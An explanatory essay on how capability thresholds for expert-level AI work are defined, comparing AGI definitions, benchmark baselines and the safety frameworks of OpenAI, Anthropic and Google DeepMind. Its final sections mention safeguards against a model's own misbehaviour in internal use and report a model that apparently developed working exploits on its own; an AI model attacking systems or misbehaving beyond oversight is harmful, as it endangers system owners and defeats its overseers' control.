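# Capability thresholds for AI systems doing expert-level professional work

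## What does "expert-level professional work" mean?

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that people use to settle a forecast, trigger a safeguard or mark a change in what work machines can do. Many thresholds are defined by comparison with human professionals. For example, a forecaster may ask when AI will match a good accountant, and an AI developer may promise extra security once its model can do what a skilled biologist can. Both rely on some notion of "expert-level professional work".

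"Professional work" has no official boundary, but in practice it covers paid, mostly non-physical work that takes years of training, such as auditing a company, drafting a contract, diagnosing a patient or defending a computer network. "Expert-level" is harder to define. Two people can agree on everything an AI system has done and still disagree about whether it has reached expert level, because they have different experts, amounts of work or standards in mind.

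### Tasks, projects, jobs and occupations

A task is a single piece of work with a recognisable result, such as valuing a security or reading an X-ray. A project combines many tasks into one requested deliverable, such as a valuation of a takeover target with its spreadsheet and board memo. The two larger units, jobs and occupations, have official US definitions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* defines a job as the set of work activities that one person performs, and an occupation as a group of jobs in which everyone performs certain defining tasks. For example, coronary care unit staff nurse is a job within the occupation of registered nurse. The classification sorts all paid work in the United States into 867 detailed occupations.

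O*NET, a US government database, breaks occupations down further, into tasks. Its *Task Statements* file holds 18,838 tasks, each linked to exactly one occupation. According to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), job holders and occupational experts rate the tasks for importance, relevance and frequency. A task counts as "core" if it scores at least 67% on relevance and averages at least 3.0 on importance, and the rest are "supplemental". O*NET has titles for 1,016 occupations but task statements for only 923, which average roughly 20 tasks each.

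O*NET lists 26 tasks for financial and investment analysts, an occupation with 368,500 employees in 2024. Some of these tasks, such as pricing securities, building financial models and drawing charts, look well suited to a test on a computer. But analysts also maintain client relationships, examine the facilities of companies they might invest in, confer with clients about restructuring debt and mentor junior colleagues. An AI system that priced securities better than any human analyst would have mastered only one of the 26 tasks.

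In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), the economists Autor and Thompson describe jobs as bundles of tasks, which is a reason not to assume that AI will take over a job gradually, one task at a time. A radiologist reads images but also consults with patients, coordinates with other physicians and manages staff. In the formal model in Autor and Thompson's 2025 journal article *Expertise*, each worker must perform every task in the bundle that machines have not taken over. They do not model why the tasks are bundled, though they suspect that handing some to another person would take too much communication or require people to be in the same place. They give the example of expense claims, which no profession exists to file for other people, since only the traveller knows why the money was spent. So a system that can do 20 of an analyst's 26 tasks has not taken over the job, although it may change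 the job a good deal.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* made a similar distinction in February 2026. It rated AI systems as highly proficient on many well-scoped tasks, but not yet capable of the range of complex tasks and long-term planning needed to fully automate many jobs. Systems have improved since, so the assessment may be out of date, but the claim that a system can do well-scoped tasks and the claim that it can fully automate a job still need separate evidence.

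### AI systems and how people test them

An AI model is a program, usually trained on data, that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term, combines one or more models with other components into an application people can use. GPT-5 was a model, for example, and ChatGPT is a system. An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a browser, files and software. Its scaffold is the software that gives it those tools, along with memory, checks and a budget. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), however, found no widely accepted definition of "agent", and catalogued tests under five proposed components, including autonomy and goal-directed behaviour.

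Whether a model reaches a threshold depends partly on the tools and time it is given. The same model may pass a test when it has a spreadsheet program and an hour to work, but fail when it must answer at once. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), therefore treats "capability elicitation", the effort to draw out what a model can do, as a separate step. Evaluators who put too little effort into this step may underestimate the model.

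Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standardised tests. Professional work seldom has a single right answer, so graders often mark it against a rubric, a list of criteria that are frequently weighted. A rubric for a company valuation might give points for a defensible discount rate and deduct points for an error in the cash flows. Over time a benchmark can reach saturation, when the best systems all score so high that it no longer separates them. The Network's guidance covers automated tests but leaves out what it calls "expert capability assessment", in which specialists judge whether a system performs at a professional level. This is the kind of test most needed to support a claim about expert work, but it is slower and more expensive to run.

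A score of 10% could be very poor or excellent, depending on how people score on the same tasks. Interpreting it requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on those tasks under stated conditions. These baselines are often missing or incompletely described. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images and found that 49 gave a human baseline, and that only one of those stated a time limit for the people.

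Test conditions affect how strong the human baseline is. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests biology skills relevant to biosecurity, recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience. It allowed them five hours per task, paid $200 for each task they finished, and banned AI assistance, using screenshots to enforce the ban. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in choosing experiments, paid its experts to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. It gave them the same computing and time budgets as the AI, and an AI assistant to write code, but no AI help with designing experiments or interpreting results. The same biologist or engineer would probably score differently under the other test's rules, so "beat the experts" means something different in each.

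### The meanings of "expert"

A licence is the easiest evidence of expertise to check. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, used contributors who held 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences between them. But a licence certifies only that its holder once met a minimum standard, and in many fields it also gives a legal right to practise, which an AI system cannot gain through a test score. Licences are an imperfect measure of ability among humans too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2018 SOC User Guide* places licensed and unlicensed workers who do the same work in the same occupation, except where the occupation is defined otherwise.

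Benchmark builders also use years of experience to define "expert", but the amount varies widely. Xpertbench required three years of practice. The 256 experts behind *APEX-Agents* (2026), which covers consulting, investment banking and corporate law, averaged 12.9 years. Other builders use degrees. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting experimental results, 74.4% of the people who set the expert baseline had doctorates and 7.7% had only a bachelor's degree.

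Years of experience are an uneven guide to skill. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) cites the psychologist James Shanteau, who argued in 1992 that expert competence is strongest where problems can be broken into parts, standards are verifiable and feedback is regular. Someone who makes forecasts for twenty years may learn little if nobody scores them. Experts can also misjudge how long their work takes. When new experts redid 96 of the APEX-Agents tasks from scratch, they took 1.37 hours on average, while the estimate had been 1.70 hours. The estimate was about a quarter too high, which matters whenever someone describes an AI system as doing "so many hours of expert work".

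A percentile is more exact. It places the reference human, the person or group used for comparison, within a distribution of practitioners, for example at the median accountant or the accountant at the 90th percentile. But hardly anyone has measured the distribution. TasteVal set its expert baseline at the best human attempt on each task, with at least two people trying each. If people were drawn at random from a profession, the best of *n* would on average fall at the *n*/(*n* + 1) point of the distribution, so the best of two would be around the 67th percentile, and reaching the 90th would take nine people. TasteVal's 24 people were far from a random sample, since they had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Its baseline is presumably higher than this calculation suggests, but no one can say which percentile it represents.

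Economists offer a definition that doesn't depend on credentials. David Autor's Noema essay *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* defines expertise as the knowledge or competency that a particular task requires. Expertise earns a premium when it is both necessary for the goal and relatively scarce. *Expertise*, a set of lecture slides by Autor and Thompson (2026), illustrates this with two jobs that prevent traffic collisions. In the United States, the median crossing guard earns $36,370 a year and the median air traffic controller earns $137,380. Both do valuable work, but far fewer people could do the controller's job.

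Autor and Thompson measured expertise by how specialised the vocabulary of each task description is. Occupations one standard deviation higher on this measure pay 16% to 31% more, even after controlling for education levels and occupation categories, so the measure captures more than formal education. Whether a task counts as expert also depends on the occupation, so proofreading is an expert task for an editorial assistant but an inexpert one for a professor.

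This account fits the intuition behind most talk of expert-level AI, that machines can now do what few people can, but it applies imperfectly to machines. In the 2025 article's model, workers who can perform a task of a given difficulty can also perform all the easier ones. That simplification is reasonable for people but not for AI, whose abilities the International AI Safety Report describes as "jagged", meaning strong on some hard tasks and weak on some easy ones. An AI's success at the hardest part of a profession is therefore weak evidence about the rest of it. A skill also stops being scarce once a machine supplies it cheaply, so anyone who defines "expert" by scarcity has to fix the date of the comparison.

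### The parts of a complete threshold

For two honest judges to apply a threshold in the same way, it has to state the reference human, the range of tasks, the quality bar (the standard work must meet to count as a success), the required reliability, and the permitted cost and human help. A threshold about deployment also needs a share of use, and a forecast needs a date. For example, "AI does expert-level work in finance by 2027" states a date but leaves nearly everything else open.

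| Part | A lenient reading | A strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reference human | An analyst with three years' practice | An analyst at the 90th percentile of the occupation |
| Range of tasks | Valuing securities | All 26 tasks of a financial and investment analyst |
| Quality bar | Usable after corrections | As good as the expert's own work |
| Reliability | One success in several attempts | 99 successes in 100, on every task |
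| Cost and human help | Any budget, with an analyst to frame the problem and check the answer | No more than the analyst's pay, with no help |
| Share of use | A pilot at one bank | Routine use at most firms in the field |
| Date | By the end of 2027 | Before 2027 begins |

One good valuation in one pilot is enough to make the sentence true on the lenient readings. On the strict ones, it stays false even if AI values securities better than any human, because AI would also have to handle the client meetings. Changing a single row can also change the answer. If a system outperforms the three-year analyst but does worse than the one at the 90th percentile, whether the sentence is true depends only on which analyst the first row specifies.

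The range of tasks that "expert level" covers often depends on which tests happen to exist. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) maps 43 agent benchmarks onto O*NET's occupations and finds them heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. It estimates that management work is 88% digital and legal work 70% digital, but management accounts for only 1.4% of the test examples and legal work for 0.3%. A claim of expert-level performance on "the available benchmarks" is therefore mostly a claim about programming.

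"Acceptable to the client" and "as good as an expert's work" are different standards, and either can be the easier one to meet. Clients may pay for work that a senior banker would send back, which makes client acceptance the easier standard. Matching the expert is easier where even experts often disappoint their clients.

Reliability matters more than it seems to, because professional tasks come in sequences. If a project has 20 steps and a system gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole project without error in 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of attempts. At 99% per step, the figure is 82%. Independence is a simplification, and a good agent catches some of its own mistakes, but a small gap in reliability on single steps can still become a large one over a whole project. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents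 its researchers' findings on agent reliability as directly relevant to the benchmark guidance from NIST, the US standards agency.

Whether an AI system "does" the work depends on its cost and how much human help it needs. If a system drafts a valuation in four minutes and an analyst spends five hours checking it, the bank has a useful tool but still needs the analyst. If the check takes ten minutes, the claim that the AI does the work looks much closer to true, even if the system's output is the same.

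The timing of these choices also matters. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state which scores would count as evidence that a capability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before or after running the test. Developers who choose the scores afterwards can set them to get the conclusion they want.

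### Capability, availability, adoption and economic effect

Capability means a system can do the work to a stated standard under stated conditions. Availability means people who want such a system can get it legally and at a known price. Adoption means people use it in live work, and this counts as deployment at scale only when a large share of a field's organisations or workers use it routinely. Economic effect means a change in output, prices, wages or employment that results from that use.

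Each of these can happen long before the next, and the last can go in a direction that can't be predicted from the first. Autor and Thompson compared two occupations whose routine tasks computers took over between 1980 and 2018. For accounting clerks, software removed mostly the simpler tasks. Their remaining work was harder, their wages rose by 39% and their employment fell by 32%. For inventory clerks, software removed the tasks that needed training, such as tracking stock and calculating prices, and left the counting and stocking. Their wages fell by 13% and their employment grew by 175%. So even if we correctly forecast that AI will take over securities valuation, we still wouldn't know whether financial analysts will become fewer and better paid, or more numerous and lower paid.

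## How is the threshold defined for professional work in general?

Several organisations have defined a threshold that covers professional work as a whole. Most call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do. Small differences in wording between these similar definitions can greatly change forecasts of when AI will meet them. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, people who expect powerful AI within a few years can easily double or triple the number of years in their median forecast by switching to another definition. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

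### The Forecasting Research Institute's definition

The most detailed definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026, the institute asked its standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records when AGI would exist. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of each occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

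If all 26 tasks listed for the financial and investment analysts in the previous section count as useful and non-physical, the 90% rule requires the AI to win on 24 and allows it to lose on two. Those two could be maintaining client relationships and mentoring junior colleagues, in which case the AI would meet the definition for analysts even though banks still needed them. As worded, the rule also counts tasks rather than hours, so a task that takes up half the week counts the same as one that comes up twice a year.

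The definition doesn't specify how reliable the system must be, so one that "can outperform" a professional might do so once or 99 times in 100. It also doesn't specify how much human help the system may have. The panel itself decides whether the threshold has been met, since the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. This is practical, because nobody is likely to test every occupation, but it means that panelists are partly forecasting one another's opinions. Those opinions may rest on a looser idea of the threshold. The institute's own footnote summarizes the threshold as beating "the top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks, which raises the reference human from the 90th percentile to the top and drops the requirement to pass in each occupation.

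### Levels of AGI and OpenAI's charter

The 90th percentile also appears in "Levels of AGI", an older Google DeepMind framework that *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed to replace a single threshold. Its lowest level of AI, "Emerging", is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, while "Superhuman" means better than everyone. The percentiles include only people who have the skill being tested, so a test of English writing compares the AI with adults who are literate and fluent in English.

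A general system is rated at a given level if it performs at that level on "most" cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging, because it wrote short essays at the Competent level but was weaker at most other tasks. They declined to specify what percentage counts as "most", though they guessed that it would be very high and probably not 100%, and they left it to others to build a test. They also held that a system should qualify by showing that it can do the tasks, even if no one deploys it. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition also requires the system to be on sale and within a cost limit, but it doesn't require anyone to use it.

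Their framework sorts systems into only two kinds, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and proposed five levels of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks an agent has mastered. These levels would help classify a system that had mastered legal and financial work but little else, since it fits neither kind well.

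In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as Morris and colleagues quote it. Unlike the panel's definition, this one requires autonomy. But it doesn't specify which humans, how much work counts as "most", or what the system may cost. Taken literally, it includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing, though Morris and colleagues doubted that OpenAI meant this, since the company had closed its robotics division in 2021. They judged the charter's threshold closest to their Exceptional level. They also objected to measuring AGI by economic value, because some abilities have no clear price and because a system produces no value until it is deployed, which law or custom may prevent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since moved away from a single threshold. Scientific American's *In the Race to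 Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes him in 2024 as no longer thinking of AGI as "a moment in time".

### Top experts and human abilities

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compares AI with the best people in a field. One of its milestones, for a single occupation, is the Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

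AI Futures Project calls its milestone for work in general Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, and has defined it in several ways. In December 2025 it required AI to be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues described it as AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks, and elsewhere in the same post as AI that can automate all white-collar work. AI could meet the "virtually all" definitions without being able to automate all white-collar work. For example, an AI that beat the best lawyers at 97% of legal tasks might satisfy "virtually all", but a law firm would still need lawyers for the other 3%.

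*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, a forum post on the same milestone, also requires the AI to be at least twice as fast as the experts and within a factor of five on cost. A later clarification of the post says an employer would prefer the AI to any human expert, leaving aside narrow experience specific to the job. This definition is closer to automation than a list of tasks is, because an employer has to consider the whole job. Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog have complained that "virtually all" means little without a number. Comments there also suggest watching for when a company's spending on AI coders approaches what it pays its human coders.

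The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, bases its AI Capability Indicators on human abilities. The indicators are nine scales, for domains such as language, reasoning, social interaction and physical movement, each with five levels. AI reaches a level when it performs "robustly and reliably" up to that point, and level 5 means simulating every aspect of the human ability. The OECD suggests level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. About thirty computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, relying on expert judgement where no good test existed. They rated the most advanced language models at roughly level 3 for language, but they finalised the ratings in November 2024, so the ratings are a poor guide to current systems.

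The OECD defends this approach by arguing that the economy has thousands of distinct tasks, each drawing on several abilities, whereas policymakers can follow nine scales. But the scales measure general abilities such as reasoning, not the work an accountant is hired to do. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that, without further validation, it is hard to tell whether a high score on a cognitive skill will carry over to practical work. The OECD also concedes that some of its scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. Because the scales rate the state of the art rather than any one system, AI could in principle reach level 5 on all nine through different systems, none of which could do a whole job.

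### "Jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, used a looser test in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026). An AI passes if it is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. "Most experts" sets the threshold just above the median expert, and there is no cost limit. Mollick acknowledges that the test leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

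Mollick tried Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 on a range of projects. He told it to launch a business that would earn $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 city and county governments, and planned a service to tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students, but he stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business. He also asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He thought the resulting website would have taken people months to make, and he found no major errors in it. But the first version was joyless and the next was a children's game, and the model did not identify either problem until he complained.

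Mollick's verdict was "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". One person's trials, with no human experts doing the same projects, can't establish how the model compares with most experts. Mollick has also applied the label to models with very different abilities. Willison (2025) quotes him using it in April 2025 for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, when the problem was that people often needed expertise to tell where the models could be trusted. By November 2026 he was describing lapses of taste and judgement in a far more capable system.

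Jaggedness can be measured more formally. Morris and colleagues (2026) take a model's score on each task and express it as *z*, the number of standard deviations above or below the human average, capped at a limit such as 3. Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these values across tasks:

*J* = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*zᵢ* − *z̄*)² ]

Here *N* is the number of tasks and *z̄* is the average of the *z* values. In their example, Gemini 2.5 Pro has *z* values of 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 in visual reasoning, so *J* is 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, has values of 2.29 and 0.47, so *J* falls to 0.91. The index measures only unevenness, so a model that was equally bad at every task would get the best possible score, 0.

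The same numbers show why a threshold shouldn't rest on an average. If human scores follow a normal distribution, the 90th percentile is at *z* = 1.28. Gemini 3 Pro's average is 1.38, which passes. But its visual reasoning alone is only at about the 68th percentile, which fails. (The illustration also mixes its reference humans, with experts for mathematics and ordinary people for visual reasoning.)

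### A worked example

Suppose someone tests an AI in 44 occupations, on 20 tasks each, about the O*NET average. It beats the reference human on 19 of the 20 tasks (95%) in 43 occupations and on 16 (80%) in the last. The Forecasting Research Institute's rule requires at least 18 wins in every occupation, so the AI fails by two tasks out of 880. It would easily pass a rule that required 90% in most occupations. It would also pass a rule that required 90% of all tasks combined, since it wins on 833 of the 880 (94.7%).

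The table applies each definition to this AI, ignoring cost and assuming the tasks were scored against that definition's reference human.

| Definition | Reference human | Range of tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Professional at the 90th percentile, as of 2025 | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation | Fails |
| Levels of AGI, "Expert" | 90th percentile of adults with the skill | Most cognitive tasks | Probably passes, but "most" has no number |
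| OpenAI's charter | "Humans" | Most economically valuable work | Passes if these occupations make up most of the economy's value |
| TED-AI | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Unclear whether 94.7% is "virtually all" |
| OECD, level 5 | Average people or experts, depending on the scale | All nine ability scales | Can't be judged from task results |
| Mollick | Most human experts | Most intellectual tasks done with a computer | Passes |

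Cost and time limits can also change whether an AI qualifies. If a task takes a professional seven hours at $100 an hour, the labour costs $700, and the Forecasting Research Institute's ceiling is five times that, or $3,500. An AI that does the task for $3,000 therefore qualifies, although hiring the professional would be cheaper. It would still qualify if it took ten hours, but it would fail the forum post's test, which has a limit of three and a half hours for this task.

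One reason for a generous ceiling is that the price of running a model of a given ability has tended to fall quickly, so a system that is too expensive this year may soon be cheap. But the ceiling covers only inference, so it excludes the $600 cost of a second professional who needs six hours to check the result. A developer could also run the AI ten times at $300 a run and stay under the ceiling, but this helps only if something other than an expensive human can pick the best attempt.

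### Does AI have to pass in every occupation?

The argument for "every" is that a small gap can block a large amount of work, so a threshold that allows a few failures may allow the most important ones. *The Shape of AI*, an earlier essay in Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, describes an AI system that produced systematic reviews of medical research more accurately than human reviewers and did twelve work-years of work in two days. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data. Those gaps accounted for less than 1% of errors but still prevented full automation.

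*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a scale on which a system reaches a level only if it passes in every family of abilities. The system's score for each family is its worst result on any set of tests in that family.

Critics reply that no person could pass such a test. Morris and colleagues (2023) defended "most" by arguing that people are generally intelligent without being consistent across all tasks, and that broad but imperfect AI would still have large effects. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with one well-educated individual, not with the combined skills of all such individuals, and calls its target "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". An AI that beats good lawyers, actuaries and architects is economy-level in this sense. "Every occupation" is therefore an odd threshold for human-level intelligence, but a reasonable one for AI that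 can do the whole economy's desk work, which is what the Forecasting Research Institute asked about.

Under this rule, the changes people care about can also happen before AI reaches the threshold. The TED-AI forum post's clarification says that full automation of AI research probably comes at a lower level than TED-AI, because TED-AI may require fixing every weakness relative to people, including in vision. A government that waited for AI to pass in every occupation could miss the automation of AI research, which speeds up AI development.

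Measurement error is a further problem for a rule that requires an AI to meet the standard in every occupation. Suppose an AI does meet it, but each occupation's test has a 1% chance of wrongly failing the AI. The chance that it passes all 44 tests is 0.99⁴⁴, or 64%. With 400 occupations, the chance is under 2%. Such a rule therefore needs very accurate tests or a provision for retesting.

The bottleneck argument is good, but it supports a stricter rule within each occupation at least as much as it supports covering every occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers every occupation but requires only 90% of the tasks in each. An AI could fail because of one small profession, or pass without being able to take over a single job if the remaining 10% of tasks still required a person. Requiring nearly all tasks within an occupation, then reporting what share of employment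 the passing occupations represent, would be more useful for forecasting effects on the labour market.

### Should the reference human stay fixed in 2025?

If the threshold doesn't specify a year, it changes as professionals adopt AI. If professionals may use the system being tested, their work includes its work, and the AI alone may never outperform them, even if they only glance at its output. Fixing the year prevents this. The OECD similarly favors comparing AI with humans, because human abilities change slowly while AI benchmarks go out of date. Morris and colleagues (2026) warn that professional skills are less stable, since AI adoption may change education and employment, which is another reason to name a year.

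The case against a fixed reference comes from the earlier paper by Morris and colleagues, which uses the example of a self-driving car. They would judge whether the car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that driver is the realistic alternative. By the same logic, a hospital choosing between an AI and a doctor in 2030 will want to compare the AI with a doctor who uses AI. A reference that changes as people adopt new tools is therefore better for deciding whom to employ, though a fixed one is better for dating an advance in capability.

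Even the fixed reference is ambiguous. Many professionals already used chatbots in 2025, and the institute's wording leaves unclear whether their performance includes that help. Testers in 2030 also won't be able to recruit 2025 professionals, so they will need work samples from that time, with a record of the conditions under which people produced them.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) would change the population rather than the date. It proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, tested under the same conditions as the AI. This suits a study of general cognition, and testers could recruit such a sample in any year. But most of these adults couldn't audit a company, so outperforming them at auditing wouldn't show expertise.

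### What if nobody can rank the work?

Percentiles make different fields comparable, and they work well where results produce a ranking, as in chess, but much professional work doesn't produce one. Suppose three partners at a consulting firm each rank three strategy memos. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the last C to A to B. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so no memo is the best and none has a definite percentile. Mollick had a milder version of this problem with the Auden website, where he couldn't always tell whether the model was weak, his taste was different, or he had failed to say what he wanted.

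Routine work has the opposite problem, because most professionals already do it without mistakes. If 95% of payroll clerks calculate a payslip correctly, the median clerk and the clerk at the 90th percentile both get it right, and a flawless AI can only tie with them. It would never meet a threshold that requires it to "outperform" them, but it would meet one that requires it to be "at least as good as" them. Counting speed or consistency over thousands of payslips would separate the clerks again, but the definition would have to include those measures explicitly.

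Percentiles also make it easy to change the reference group without noticing. Morris and colleagues (2023) defined their levels by comparison with skilled adults, but they rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw. The rating might have been lower if they had compared it with illustrators.

The OECD criticises definitions like "outperforms 100% of humans" as abstract and hard to measure, and prefers written descriptions of what AI can do at each level. These are easier to understand, but experts still have to judge which description fits. A hiring test replaces the ranking against humans with a decision employers already make, which is whom to hire. But employers also care about price, legal liability and whether clients want to deal with a person, so an AI could do better work than any candidate and still not be hired.

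## When does expert-level ability trigger safeguards or legal duties?

The thresholds in the previous section measure what labour AI could replace. Developers and lawmakers also use thresholds based on the harm a model makes possible, to decide when it needs protection against misuse or when nobody may build it. An AI could do the work of every tax accountant in a country without making a biological attack more likely, while a model that guided amateurs past the steps where they usually fail at growing a virus might be of little use to an employer.

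Work thresholds and safety thresholds both often use an expert as the benchmark. Work thresholds compare the AI's performance with the expert's, while safety thresholds often measure how much of an expert's help the model can give an attacker who would otherwise have had to recruit one.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties levels of model capability to required safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. It sets two thresholds in each area. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and one at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented kind of threat. "Severe harm" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

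| Threshold | Operative words | Reference human | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known threats | A novice with basic technical training and the tools of 2021 | Secure the model, and add misuse safeguards before release |
| Biology, Critical | "Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or make a threat with no human help | An expert | Halt development until it has specified Critical safeguards |
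| Cyber, High | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | None | As for biology, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour in large-scale internal use |
| Cyber, Critical | Exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", or novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | None, though the exploits must need no human help | Halt, as above |
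| AI research, High | Like giving each researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | A mid-career engineer, against a 2024 baseline | Secure the model |
| AI research, Critical | "A superhuman research-scientist agent", or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | A research scientist | Halt, as above |

The exploits in the cyber row are "zero-day" exploits, which attack flaws that the software's maintainers don't yet know about.

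In biology, the High threshold concerns novices, but OpenAI tests for it partly by comparing models with experts. In three of the four tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the warning score is the 80th percentile of a group of experts. One of these tests, on repairing faulty laboratory procedures, used a group of 12 scientists with doctorates, so its warning score of 36.4% is roughly the third-best scientist's score. The reasoning is that a model that troubleshoots as well as a good virologist could take the place of one for a novice who has no virologist to ask. That is plausible, but the tests don't show that the novice could follow the advice in a laboratory, so OpenAI also draws on studies in which people do the laboratory work with and without AI.

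The novice threshold also doesn't specify how many novices the model must enable. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that it could be 0.01% of them or all of them. If a million people have the basic training, that is the difference between 100 potential attackers and a million. The critique also calls the High threshold for cyber vague, and warns that AI may greatly strengthen human hackers before it "automates" anything.

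AI research is the area where safety and work thresholds nearly coincide, because the harm would come from AI replacing workers. If AI does the researchers' work, capabilities could grow faster than anyone can check them. The High threshold is worded much like a hiring decision, and it uses the fixed reference year that the Forecasting Research Institute also chose for its definition of AGI.

None of these thresholds triggers safeguards automatically. OpenAI runs automated tests with warning scores set in advance, and then an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence, including how good the tests were. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper study. It also recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements if a rival releases an equally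 dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change adds no meaningful risk.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The other two leading developers chose different reference humans. Companies rewrite these policies often, so it matters which version one compares.

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model reached the first weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. This group is close to OpenAI's "novice". The next threshold was substantial help to state weapons programmes that already have expert teams. For AI research, the first threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. The policy had no formal cyber threshold,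 but Anthropic committed to keep studying the risk. A model that reached the first weapons threshold needed safeguards that would withstand persistent misuse and security good enough to stop most criminal groups from stealing it.

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reached a "critical capability level" needed tighter security and a reasoned case that release would be safe. A model reached the levels for weapons and cyberattacks if it gave attackers enough help to raise the expected harm to a severe scale. The weapons level referred to attackers with low to medium resources, while the cyber level did not specify a kind of attacker. One level for AI research required that AI had already accelerated progress well beyond its historical rate, and another required that AI could, at a comparable cost, replace any Google team working on improving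 AI.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could all describe the same AI system accurately and still report different results. Suppose an AI could replace a newly hired remote researcher but not an experienced team. It would have crossed Anthropic's threshold for AI research but not Google's automation level. It would have crossed OpenAI's High threshold if a tireless junior colleague is as useful to a researcher as a mid-career assistant.

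### The Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI confirms in the system card that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in that area only in February.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had Critical capability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, it concluded that the model met the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

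The evidence included working exploits that Astra developed on its own against a widely used browser and an operating system. An outside tester, Irregular, found that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems and exploits "of all severity levels", and no published test measures either directly. The rating is therefore an expert judgment, which the framework allows, that the evidence comes close enough to the definition.

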